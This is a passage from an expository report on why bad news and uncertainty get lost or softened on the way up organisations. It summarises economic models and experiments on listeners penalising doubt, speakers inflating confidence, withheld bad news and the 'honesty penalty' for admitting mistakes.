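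Cancelling below 40% instead of 50% costs the company about $870 on average, because it runs some projects that lose money, but saves about $2,130 in bonuses. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that a boss who wants hard work should promise to let some losing projects continue. If she cannot make that promise believable, she may do better not to ask for warnings. The best cut-off moves closer to the break-even point as the sums at stake grow relative to the bonuses, so the argument gives little support for continuing a project whose failure would be a disaster.

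In this model, protecting advisers after failures, as Lukyanov and colleagues proposed, can discourage warnings. If the second contract also paid the manager $2,000 after a failure, he would warn only when the chance of success fell below about 23%. Protection makes sense for a company whose advisers are too cautious to recommend good projects, but it would make things worse in a company that hears about bad projects too late.

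Levitt and Snyder give examples of arrangements that fit their model, but note that they cannot test it directly without systematic data. Honour codes often promise a lighter punishment to those who come forward. Independent auditors can deliver bad news because they did not cause it, but an auditor who later finds that he missed a fraud has the same reason to hide it as anyone else. Consultants have a similar advantage until they start helping to change the organisation.

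### Losses along a chain of command

In each model so far, one person reports to one boss. In a large company, a warning may pass through several managers, each of whom can stop it. Suppose there are four, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. (The resemblance to the 0.41 in Dye's model is a coincidence.) For 90% of warnings to reach the top, each manager would have to pass on more than 97% of those they receive.

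The same arithmetic applies when managers soften a number. If an engineer estimates a 10% risk and each of the four managers trims it by a fifth, the figure that reaches the top is 4.1%. Each change could pass for a reasonable adjustment. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock on a related effect he called "whispering down the lane", in which errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Tullock's errors can distort a message in any direction, whereas trimming always makes the risk look smaller.

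The 41% figure holds only if the managers act independently, and they probably don't. If all four passed on or ignored the same warnings, 80% would reach the top. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose half of all warnings are mild and each manager passes them on with probability 0.95, while the other half are awkward and the probability is 0.65. The average is still 0.8, and about 50% of warnings reach the top, but this includes 81% of the mild ones and only 18% of the awkward ones. In this case, the simple calculation underestimates how many warnings arrive overall and overestimates how many awkward ones do.

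Managers may also influence one another. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who would rather not believe bad news. In the model, denial spreads when it harms others and limits itself when it benefits them. A manager whose colleagues are ignoring a problem may find the problem harder to face. If so, a second manager's silence is weak evidence that the first was right.

The calculation for trimmed numbers also holds only if nobody corrects for the trimming. An executive who knew that four managers had each cut the risk by a fifth could divide 4.1% by 0.41 and recover the original 10%. If she knew only that each had trimmed somewhere between a tenth and a third, the original estimate could have been anywhere from about 6% to 21%. Correction also penalises honesty, as it does when everyone bluffs about precision. If one of the four managers passes the number on unchanged, the executive hears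 5.1% and corrects it to 12.5%, which makes the project look riskier than it is.

A warning that never arrives is harder to correct for. Suppose one project in five has a serious fault, and someone at the bottom always notices and reports it. If 41% of warnings reach the executive, hearing nothing should lower her estimate of a fault only from 20% to about 13%. She would be wrong to treat silence as proof that the project is sound, or to assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers would.

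The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the right one is hard to find. In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) observed that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upward.

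## Experiments on listeners: is stated uncertainty punished?

The reputation models assume that listeners think less of someone who gives a wide interval. Psychologists have tested this by giving people messages that differ only in how much doubt they express, then asking what they think of the speaker or observing whether they take the advice. Many of the experiments use topics such as football scores, where doubt is not bad news for anyone, so they can separate a dislike of doubt from a dislike of delay.

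The results seem to conflict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that rationality depends on an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty, "but it is not what people and organizations want". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) contrasts this remark with experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, in which participants were quite happy to accept uncertain advice.

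### Preferring the surer speaker

In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone published evidence for a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb by which people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. The rule is often sensible, since people tend to be surer about subjects they know well, but it also rewards people who are surer than they should be. Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, cite studies in which overconfident people gained status and were more likely to be chosen as advisers.

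*Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) tested a software developer's claim that managers would take a very wide range in an estimate as "a total lack of competence". The participants were 37 professionals at a Norwegian software company, all with some experience of managing projects. After a short training in intervals and confidence levels, they imagined that two developers had each estimated the effort needed for the same five tasks. They saw both sets of estimates and the effort each task actually took.

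In one scenario, the developers gave the same best estimates and both claimed 90% confidence, but gave different ranges. For a task with a best estimate of 10, one gave a range of 8 to 15 and the other 5 to 30. The narrow ranges contained the actual effort for three of the five tasks, and the wide ones for four. In the other scenario, the developers gave the same ranges, which were right three times out of five. One claimed 90% confidence and the other claimed 60%, which was how often the ranges were right.

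| Scenario | Question | Surer developer | Better-calibrated developer | No difference or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or wide ranges | Whose estimates would you prefer? | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| | Who knew more about the tasks? | 29 | 1 | 7 |
| | Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| 90% or 60% confidence | Whose estimates would you prefer? | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| | Who knew more about the tasks? | 15 | 11 | 11 |
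| | Who knew more about the uncertainty? | 3 | 23 | 11 |

By 29 to 1, these managers took a narrow range as evidence that a developer knew the work, which is the inference that the models of reputation rely on. Yet in the second scenario, 11 of the 15 people who preferred the developer claiming 90% confidence recognised that the other developer knew more about the uncertainty. Jørgensen and colleagues concluded that the participants treated knowledge of a task and knowledge of its uncertainty as different, even opposite, things.

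The preference for narrow ranges had some justification. Five tasks are a small sample, and a developer whose 90% ranges were right 90% of the time would still miss at least two tasks in five about 8% of the time. A range of 5 to 30 is also hard to plan around. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that managers like definite predictions partly because they make planning easier.

The even split in the second scenario suggests that listeners penalise lower stated confidence less than a wider range. The release manager from the earlier example can choose between the two, because her 300 clean runs support both "below 1%, with 95% confidence" and "below 0.3%, with 60% confidence". If her listeners resemble the Norwegian managers, they may respond better to the second version. It is just as honest, though a busy executive might remember the 0.3% and forget the 60%.

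A set of experiments at Stanford comes closest to confirming Kahneman's remark. Alzahawi (2024) and Francis Flynn proposed five experiments to test rival predictions about leaders who voice uncertainty. Doing so might make leaders look incompetent, or it might make them seem humble and authentic. It might help in moderate amounts and harm in small or large ones, or its effect might depend on how well followers tolerate uncertainty. The results, published in 2025, supported only the prediction that leaders would look incompetent. Participants rated leaders who expressed uncertainty as less effective, less competent and less warm. They took less advice from these leaders, were less likely to select them and gave them smaller rewards. Moderate amounts of uncertainty brought no benefit, and followers who tolerated uncertainty well reacted no differently.

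### Advice that comes with a range

Gaertig and Simmons suspected that earlier researchers had confused a speaker's lack of confidence with uncertainty in the advice itself. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they varied the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants received advice before forecasting events such as the results of sports matches. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". Some predicted a definite outcome, such as a win for the Chicago Cubs, while others gave the Cubs a 57% chance, called them "more likely" to win, or predicted a range of points.

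Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave ranges or probabilities, and sometimes rated the latter higher. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review, was that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added the word "probably".

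Gaertig and Simmons had already measured how much people liked an adviser. Their *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...?* (2023) measured whether people took the advice. Its 12 studies had 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accuracy. Most of the studies concerned sport, one concerned deaths from COVID-19, and one asked about other people's preferences in a survey. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's best guess. Half or more of them also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, with 45 as the best guess. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's.

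In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of these the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small. In the largest study, with 3,842 people, participants chose the adviser's number 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without one. In ten of the studies the adviser was a statistical model, which, unlike an employee, has no reputation to protect. But the two studies with a human adviser showed gains at least as large. In one of them, participants chose the adviser's number 34.8% of the time without an interval and about 41% of the time with either a 75% or a 95% interval.

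The pair found two likely reasons for the effect. In the study with the 75% and 95% intervals, people rated the adviser's best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval, although the guess was the same. Listeners can also learn from an interval that their own guess is implausible. Among people in that study whose own guess lay outside the 95% interval, the share who took the advice rose from 36% to 46%. Among those whose guess lay inside it, the share fell from 32% to 28%, a drop small enough to be chance. In the COVID-19 study, people whose guess lay inside the interval gave the advice significantly less weight than similar people who saw no interval.

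The release manager's honest interval runs from 0% to 1%, so a product director who already believes that the system never fails will find his own figure inside it. If he reacts like the people in the COVID-19 study, the interval may make him more comfortable with his view, even if he admires the release manager for giving it.

Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the adviser's best guesses were random numbers, yet adding an interval raised the share of people who followed the guesses from 31.1% to 35.4%. In the terms of the earlier models, stating an interval is still cheap talk, because an incompetent adviser can do it as easily as a good one, so listeners who treat it as a sign of care can be wrong.

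### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Løhre and Teigen offer one way to reconcile the two sides. Uncertainty can be internal, when the speaker lacks knowledge ("I am not sure"), or external, when the world is hard to predict ("a 57% chance", said of a match). They expected listeners to penalise internal uncertainty more.

In their first study, 259 people from the United Kingdom and Ireland read about a chief executive who could afford only one of two projects, and about a health minister choosing how to fight an outbreak of resistant bacteria. Before choosing, each leader said "I am quite certain", "I am quite uncertain", "it is quite certain" or "it is quite uncertain" which option had more promise. Participants rated the leaders from 1 to 7 on five items related to competence.

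| | "I am" | "It is" |
|---|---|---|
| Quite certain | 4.93 | 4.72 |
| Quite uncertain | 3.82 | 4.69 |

Leaders who admitted to personal uncertainty lost more than a point. Those who attributed the uncertainty to the situation lost almost nothing.

The effect was smaller when Løhre and Teigen pooled their experiments, with average ratings differing by 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = 0.45). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a leader who said "it is uncertain" would be higher than one of a leader who said "I am uncertain" about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The 95% interval for *d* runs from 0.16 to 0.74, which corresponds to about 55% to 70%. The wording probably matters, but the size of its effect is quite uncertain.

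The distinction also helps explain the Stanford results. Alzahawi and Flynn described their question as a choice between expressing conviction and vulnerability, and vulnerability is closer to "I am not sure" than to a range of scores. The difference between leaders and advisers explains less. Løhre and Teigen's leaders could state external uncertainty with almost no penalty, while listeners in the 2018 studies penalised advisers for saying "I am not sure".

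A speaker's existing reputation may matter more than their role. Løhre and Teigen describe an experiment by Cojuharenco and Karelaia in which a leader either proposed a tentative conclusion or put the same idea as a question. Asking the question made any leader seem humbler, but it made the leader seem less competent only if people already doubted the leader's competence. If this carries over to reports, a manager with a strong record can admit doubt without seeming less competent, but a new manager may not be able to.

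An adviser could use the distinction to mislead, by saying "it is uncertain" about something she could have checked. Løhre and Teigen's participants seem to have partly sensed this, since they rated leaders who expressed internal uncertainty ("I am uncertain") as more honest about their uncertainty. But they also rated those leaders as less competent.

When asked directly, the same participants said that leaders should be open about uncertainty and should not exude confidence. A company that asks its managers whether they welcome candour may therefore get a sincere "yes" that is a poor guide to how they will judge the next person who offers it. However, Løhre and Teigen (2020) reported in an early version of the work, *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, that a large minority preferred leaders to appear confident.

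That early version also included a leader who responded to uncertainty by gathering more information. Participants rated this leader as more competent than one who chose an option straight away, whichever kind of uncertainty the leader expressed. The participants lost nothing by the delay, though, so the result may not hold for a manager who wants more tests.

### How wide is too wide

Replacing "I am not sure" with an interval does not solve the release manager's problem, because the Norwegian managers heavily preferred narrow intervals to wide ones. A later experiment also allows a comparison between intervals and point estimates. In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen asked 236 project managers and developers in Poland, Romania and Ukraine to compare four developers who had estimated the same project.

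| Estimate in work-hours | Most competent | Least competent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 6% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 13% |
| 900 to 1,100 | 74% | 1% |
| 500 to 1,500 | 9% | 55% |

The moderate interval did much better than both point estimates, which agrees with Gaertig and Simmons. The wide interval did worst, which agrees with the earlier Norwegian study. Participants also distrusted 1,020, the most exact figure. Jørgensen contrasts this with research on factual questions, such as the length of the Nile, where people take a more exact answer as a sign of knowledge. His participants may have known from experience that nobody can predict a software project to the nearest 20 hours.

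Gaertig and Simmons similarly suggest that listeners value a sign that the adviser has thought about uncertainty, as long as the interval is not so narrow or wide that it tells them nothing. In their baseball studies, the intervals extended nine hits either side of the best guess, so a prediction of 18 hits came with a range of 9 to 27. That is proportionally as wide as 500 to 1,500 hours, and it did not put people off.

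The difference may come from whether participants could compare estimates. In the 2023 studies, each participant saw one adviser, who either gave an interval or didn't. Jørgensen's participants saw several estimates side by side, some with wider intervals than others. If comparison is the reason, a manager who admits uncertainty is less likely to be penalised when she reports alone than when a more confident colleague reports on a similar product at the same meeting.

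Disagreement between colleagues may reduce trust more than a wide interval does. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that most of the harmful effects came from disagreement among experts. Those experiments studied how the public responds to science, but the finding suggests that two teams reporting "0.1%" and "1%" may lose more trust than one team reporting a range that covers both.

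Data limits cast doubt on the evidence itself. If tests may not resemble real use, even the interval may be wrong. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes three public health experiments on this kind of uncertainty, with 6,489 people. The researchers labelled the quality of the evidence as high, low or ambiguous, or did not mention it. People reacted more strongly to the low label than to the high one. A manager may therefore lose more trust by saying that her evidence is weak than she would gain by saying that it is strong.

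Some of that loss is deserved, because people ought to put less weight on a number when they learn that the evidence behind it is poor. It becomes a punishment only if they also think less of the person who told them than of a colleague who had equally poor evidence and kept quiet about it. An experiment that measures only trust in the information cannot distinguish a sensible reaction from an unfair one.

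### Reflective listeners and known outcomes

Listeners also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the context suggested that the matter was fairly certain. The pattern appeared in forecasts about finance, products and sport.

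Palmeira and Heath also found that an adviser could appear more expert by varying her confidence from one prediction to the next, even if her average confidence fell. This suggests that a manager who is sure about some products and unsure about others may gain credibility, because she appears to look at the evidence each time. A manager who attaches the same caveat to every report would not get this benefit.

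Reflective listeners should be more common in a technical review than among online volunteers, and the review also gives people something better than confidence to judge by. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, note that the confidence heuristic should matter most where people cannot easily share their evidence or put it into arguments. When a question has a provable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. The release manager can show her test logs and the calculation behind her 1% if the meeting gives her time, but an executive who sees only a summary has little besides its tone to judge by.

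Knowing the outcome might help even more. Tenney and colleagues studied this with witnesses, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun with advisers. Løhre and Teigen conclude from such studies that confident people lose more credibility than cautious ones when they turn out to be wrong. They add that feedback is often late, costly or missing, which lets confident people keep their advantage however accurate they are. Both points fit the models in which the risk of being found out deters bluffing.

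Software managers, however, reacted less strongly to errors than one might hope. The 35 who preferred the narrow ranges in the Norwegian study could see the actual results. In the later experiment, Jørgensen told half of the participants that the project had taken 800 hours and the other half 1,200. Both figures are outside the range of 900 to 1,100 and inside the range of 500 to 1,500. Yet 69% of the first group and 55% of the second named the narrow range as the most accurate estimate, and 52% of each group named the wide one as the least accurate. Jørgensen suggests that people may read "900 to 1,100" loosely, or may prefer a useful range that narrowly misses to a vague one that is right.

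A witness's mistake can be plain to anyone, but it takes many software estimates to show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, and few people keep count in their heads. Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that showing people an adviser's past performance did not change the effect of adding an interval. So an organisation that wants to use outcomes to discipline overprecise reporters probably has to count for its managers how often results fall outside the stated ranges.

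### From volunteers to a boss who decides promotions

These experiments vary the wording at random and keep everything else the same, so they can show that the wording itself changes what listeners think. Observing managers in a real company could hardly show this, because those who admit doubt may also differ in skill, seniority or the difficulty of their projects.

Many of the listeners, though, were online volunteers paid about a pound or a dollar to judge a stranger from a sentence or two, and they never heard from that stranger again. A boss may have worked with a manager for years, so a single phrase should matter less. Jørgensen warned that his results might not hold when people know more about the estimator. The findings probably apply better to a senior executive who meets the manager twice a year and knows her mainly through summaries.

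A boss may also have a stake in the answer. An executive whose bonus depends on the release has a reason to prefer low numbers and to find fault with anyone who gives a high one. Gaertig and Simmons paid their participants, who had no stake in whether the Cubs won, for accuracy. An experiment like that cannot measure the pressure a boss's stake creates, which may well be stronger than any dislike of intervals.

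The Stanford experiments are closer to a promotion decision in that they measured selection and rewards, but the participants were judging a leader from below. In the software studies, managers judged developers, as they would in a promotion decision, but the studies measured only opinions about invented people. Attitudes may also change. In emlyon's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, Keating and Walker describe two online experiments in which managers watched a short video, then imagined an expert who was open about their limitations. Managers whose video explained the value of humble experts rated this person as more of an expert than did managers who saw a video about confident experts or negotiation. Keating and Walker do not yet know whether the effect lasts.

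If these penalties carry over to the workplace, even modest ones could matter, because managers compete for promotion. Suppose a committee promotes whichever of two equally able managers has made the better impression, and it rates one of them 0.45 standard deviations lower because of how she words her doubts. Her chance of promotion falls from 50% to about 38%. If the committee averages its impressions over four reports, with the same penalty each time, her chance falls to about 26%, because averaging reduces the random variation between reports but not the penalty. These figures assume that the committee has no other information. Evidence of how accurate each manager's past reports were would reduce the effect of wording, but only if someone in the company had kept it.

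## Experiments on speakers: inflated confidence and withheld bad news

Listeners' preferences shape reports only if speakers respond to them. To test whether they do, researchers compare what people tell an audience with what they privately believe or know. This is hard to do inside a company, where nobody records what a manager thought before a meeting.

### Advice for sale

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people try to sell their advice. Advisers competed for customers in one experiment and had a single customer each in another. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. Competition also increased overconfidence in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others. If this carries over to companies, two teams competing for one launch slot may each sound surer than either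 would alone.

Radzevick and Moore thought customers were largely responsible for advisers' overconfidence because they rewarded confidence and punished mistakes too lightly. If so, advisers should become more careful once customers punish overconfidence. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) tested this with 216 online participants. Each predicted whether ten stocks would end above a reference price and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, of being right. About half did so in private. The others advised a partner with less information, who saw their stated confidence and decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each sale earned the adviser a ticket in a $50 raffle.

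The partner was really a computer program that imitated earlier participants. In the first round it favoured confident advisers. After that, high confidence reduced an adviser's chance of making the next sale if the prediction was wrong and brought no benefit if it was right, so modest confidence was the better policy.

The advisers did not adopt it. They stated about three percentage points more confidence than the people deciding in private, and a gap remained in the tenth round. The gap was small compared with the overconfidence in both groups. Participants were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time, so most of the overconfidence was present even without an audience.

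The experiment also leaves open whether harsher or clearer punishment would reduce overconfidence. Only 16 advisers saw a strong link between their overconfidence and lost sales, too few to tell whether advisers who see that link adapt. But feedback at work is usually worse than in the experiment. A manager who reports every quarter would need two and a half years to get through ten rounds, and might wait months to learn whether each forecast was right.

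### Exaggerating on purpose

Trying to impress a customer might have made advisers believe in themselves, so their extra confidence could have been sincere. To test this, Van Zant had 362 people make predictions as advisers and then repeat them in private, under a scoring scheme that paid best for honest confidence. Half stated the chance that "I can accurately tell you" where the stock would end up, and the other half stated the chance that the stock would end up above or below the line.

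When the wording was about themselves, people claimed more confidence as advisers than they did in private minutes later. When it was about the stock, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Van Zant concluded that the exaggeration was deliberate, because people who had talked themselves into believing their claims should have repeated them in private.

Løhre and Teigen found that listeners penalise "I am uncertain" more than "it is uncertain", and this experiment suggests that speakers are sensitive to the same distinction. Van Zant advises managers to ask how likely an event is rather than how confident people are in their own judgement. The chair of a release meeting might get a more honest answer by asking "How likely is the system to delete a file?" than by asking "How sure are you of your number?"

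Some researchers had suggested that people overstate their confidence to be helpful, because listeners find a definite answer more informative. In a further experiment with 220 people, Van Zant removed the reward for making a sale from half of the advisers. Those who kept the reward exaggerated their confidence, while those without it expressed, if anything, slightly less confidence than they did in private.

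The next experiment, which used intervals, is closer to the release manager's choice. About 360 people estimated the weights of strangers in photographs, giving a range they were 90% sure of for each person. The ranges contained the true weight only 61% of the time. Participants gave one set of ranges in private and another that a stranger might use to judge their expertise. Their public ranges were narrower than their private ones only when looking expert could earn them up to $10. The narrowing was slight, about 0.15 standard deviations, and barely statistically significant.

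Van Zant also surveyed 94 people who give advice for a living, in fields such as finance, law and marketing. Each recalled one occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for a client, a bonus or their job, and one when it did not. When it mattered, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it did not. The participants chose the occasions, which may have differed in other ways, but their admissions show that such exaggeration happens outside the laboratory.

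Van Zant notes that earlier attempts to detect people exaggerating for an audience mostly failed, and that most of them remain unpublished. The effect may therefore be limited to settings, such as release meetings, where speakers know that others are judging their competence and stand to gain from looking good.

### Keeping mum

Managers also face the problem of withheld bad news. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes Rosen and Tesser's 1970 experiment, which gave the MUM effect its name. While each participant worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home, in some cases for good news and in others for bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the absent person arrived.

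Of the 36 participants, 35 told him there was a message. But only 26% of those who had heard that the news was bad told him so, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call, compared with 82% of those who had good news. (The percentages fit 5 people out of 19 and 14 out of 17.) Most people with bad news told him to call home but left out the reason, much as an engineer might say only "you may want to look at the test results".

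In a follow-up two years later, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee had participants take a message for one of two people who had just left the room. If the recipient came back first, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other person came back first, 85% told them about the call and whether the news was good or bad. If employees are similarly willing to discuss bad news with people it does not affect, a problem may be common knowledge among colleagues while the executive responsible for the product hears nothing about it.

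People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more cards with good news for the recipient than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

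The effect may be weaker when delivering the news is someone's job. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who had to tell subordinates the decisions on their budget requests. The researchers expected them to refuse requests by memo to avoid doing so in person, but the students chose to deliver bad news face to face significantly more often than by telephone or memo. However, the students could not stay silent, and their subordinates had no power over them.

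### Why messengers hesitate

Messengers may hold back bad news because they fear blame, want to avoid an unpleasant moment, or want to spare the recipient. The remedy depends on the motive, because a promise not to punish messengers helps only those who fear punishment. Dibble's (2008) thesis, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, reports that most earlier experiments pointed to self-interest, with messengers worrying about how the recipient would see them. Dibble suspected this was because those messengers were usually strangers to the recipient, so he had 165 people give either a friend or a stranger the result of a bogus test. They waited longer before revealing a low score than a high one, and friendship made no difference.

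Dibble studied recordings of these conversations and found that messengers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Their doubt may have been kind, and it was correct, since the test was fake. But mentioning the limits of data only when the result is unwelcome misleads people who rely on the data. A team does the same thing when it calls its tests unrealistic after a failure but doesn't mention realism after a clean run.

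A third study in the thesis, with 114 people, also included average scores. Participants were more reluctant and slower to pass on average scores than high ones, and more reluctant and slower still with low ones.

Dibble's later experiment suggested a kinder motive. Dibble had 309 students imagine that they had glimpsed a friend's exam score, and asked how much they feared distressing the friend, being blamed, or making a bad impression. Students whose fear of distressing the friend was one standard deviation higher were 0.79 standard deviations more reluctant to pass on the news, with the other fears held constant. The figure for fear of blame was 0.12, and fear of making a bad impression did not clearly matter. The three fears tended to go together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

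The students were also thinking about a close friend who had caused his own failure, and they reported feelings without having to act. A manager reporting to a vice-president has more reason to think about her own promotion than the students did, and less reason to think about the recipient's feelings. Dibble's result is better evidence that concern for the recipient alone can produce silence than that it usually does so at work.

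### Disliking the messenger

Fear of the recipient's reaction to bad news is partly justified. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people disliked innocent bearers of bad news. Big Think's *“Shooting the messenger” is a real condition, explain scientists* describes one in which participants could win an extra $2 in a random draw. Those who lost found the person who told them so less likeable, although the result was plainly due to luck.

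People disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and their dislike went together with a mistaken belief that the messenger had meant harm. The dislike weakened when John and colleagues made clear that the messenger meant well. This suggests that a manager should raise a concern early, so that the final result surprises nobody, and make clear that she wants the product to succeed. The ratings measured likeability, though, so they do not show that a boss would think a messenger less competent or refuse her a promotion.

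The messengers in these experiments had not caused the bad news. Managers often have to report their own failures, which gives them another reason to stay silent. *Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) found, across eleven samples totalling 1,238 people, that participants shared their failures less than their successes, even though the failures contained more information.

### The honesty penalty

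Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, studied how blame affects people who have made a mistake at work. In their model, a manager has two workers, each of whom may make a mistake and is the only one to know about it. Each can admit a mistake or stay silent. The manager then chooses between an ambitious project, which always fails if anyone has made a mistake, and a safe backup. The ambitious project sometimes fails by bad luck too, which gives silent workers some cover. Once the result is known, the manager can deduct money from each worker's pay. Sloof and colleagues assume that the punishment depends on blame and honesty:

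punishment = (blame weight × share of blame × loss from failure) − (honesty weight × share of credit × gain from switching)

The loss from failure is how much less a failed project pays than a successful one. The gain from switching is how much more the backup pays than a failed project. A worker's share of the blame is the chance that he alone made a mistake, plus half the chance that both did. A worker gets all the credit if only he admits a mistake, half if both workers do, and none if he stays silent.

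For example, suppose success pays each person €10, failure €2 and the backup €4, as in the first experiment. Each worker makes a mistake half the time and admits 60% of mistakes, and both weights are 0.1. If only Anna admits a mistake, the manager still suspects her colleague Ben, who stayed silent. A worker has a 20% chance of having made a mistake and hidden it and a 50% chance of having made none, so the probability that Ben is hiding one is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Anna's share of the blame is 86% and Ben's is 14%. Anna loses 0.1 × 0.86 × €8 − 0.1 × €2, or €0.49, and Ben loses €0.11.

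| Who admits a mistake | Anna's punishment | Ben's punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Anna | €0.49 | €0.11 | €0.60 |
| Both | €0.30 | €0.30 | €0.60 |
| Neither, and the project fails | €0.33 | €0.33 | €0.66 |

In this example the team is punished least when someone speaks up, yet Anna does worse by speaking up alone than by keeping quiet. Anna is punished less if Ben speaks up, whatever she does herself. Averaged over what Ben might do, admitting a mistake costs Anna about €0.16, which Sloof and colleagues call the honesty penalty.

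The penalty should grow with the value of success, because the manager is angrier when the team has lost more. In the example, it rises to about €0.58 if success pays €20. The model therefore predicts that workers hide more mistakes when success would have been worth more.

### What people did

Sloof and colleagues tested the model in three studies. In one, they asked 243 people to imagine managing a small factory. A mechanic might make a servicing mistake. If he admitted it, the factory could limit the damage and make $400 that day, but if he hid it, the machine would break down and the factory would make nothing. A normal day's profit was $600 for some participants and $10,000 for others. Participants then set the mechanic's bonus, knowing that the average was $1,000.

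| Normal daily profit | Bonus after an admitted mistake | Bonus after an unexplained breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $874 | $408 |
| $10,000 | $674 | $377 |

As the model predicts, people punished an admitted mistake more when it cost the factory more. Admitting the mistake still paid better than hiding it at both cost levels, but the advantage fell from $466 at the lower cost to $297 at the higher one.

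The other two studies involved real money and real mistakes. In the first experiment, which came before the factory study, 264 participants played 20 rounds in teams of one manager and two workers. Workers did simple sums and named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, which is easy to get wrong in a hurry. The manager could deduct up to €2 a round from the two workers combined, at no personal cost, and nobody found out about hidden mistakes.

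Workers made mistakes in 51% of rounds and hid 34% of those mistakes. When a team admitted a mistake, managers switched to the backup about 95% of the time, so each team member earned €3.88 on average, compared with €2.17 when the team hid one.

Managers deducted less in total after an admission (€0.60) than after an unexplained failure (€0.84). But when only one worker admitted a mistake, he lost €0.54, while a colleague who had hidden his own mistake lost €0.09. On average, admitting a mistake cost a worker €0.18 more than hiding it.

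The prediction about stakes failed. Workers hid 33% of mistakes when success paid €10 and 35% when it paid €20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The honesty penalty was, if anything, smaller at the higher stakes. Keeping the same team together for ten rounds did not help either, although a manager in a lasting team has a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

Sloof and colleagues ran a second experiment with 144 people to test whether the €2 limit had held managers back. They raised the limit to €12 and set success payoffs at €8 or €40. Workers hid 43% of mistakes, not significantly more than before, and again the stakes made no difference. Managers mostly did not use the larger punishments. When a project failed and nobody had admitted a mistake, they deducted nothing half the time. The honesty penalty averaged €0.17, which was too small and variable to distinguish from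 zero.

The imagined factory and the paid experiments gave different results on whether larger losses bring more blame. Sloof and colleagues suggest that managers facing real workers may blame them no more for an accidental mistake that causes a large loss than for one that causes a small loss, but they did not test this.

### Hiding when honesty pays

The punishments cannot explain why workers hid so many mistakes. In the first experiment, admitting a mistake was worth €2 to a worker whenever it led the manager to switch, and the average penalty was less than a tenth of that. Sloof and colleagues calculate that workers who cared only about money would stay silent only if they believed there was at least a 93% chance that their colleague would make a mistake and admit it. Workers' estimates of how often others made and admitted mistakes put the chance at about 37%, and the true figure was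 about a third.

Workers in the second experiment who expected others to be honest were more honest themselves, the opposite of what one would expect if people were leaving the admission to a colleague. Workers may have cared about fairness, or they may have excused their own silence by assuming that others were silent too.

Sloof and colleagues suspect that workers hid mistakes because they wanted to look capable, even to anonymous teammates. In the lasting teams, workers whose managers never punished still hid about 33% of their mistakes, close to the rate in teams whose managers did punish. This supports the explanation, but only four managers never punished anyone.

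*To hide or not to hide?* (Baader, Bowen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, varied whether workers could report a mistake anonymously and how likely the organisation was to act on the report. Workers had reason to fear being fired, and they could not tell whether they or their circumstances had caused the mistake. Reporting rose by about 20 percentage points, and the organisation earned more, when the researchers reduced both workers' fear and the futility of speaking up.

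In the Amsterdam experiments, reporting was rarely futile, since managers nearly always acted on reports, but it was never anonymous. Anonymity protects people from both embarrassment and dismissal, so the result of Baader and colleagues does not show whether fear of embarrassment or fear of dismissal had kept workers quiet. Anonymity would also be of little use to the release manager, whose name is on the report.

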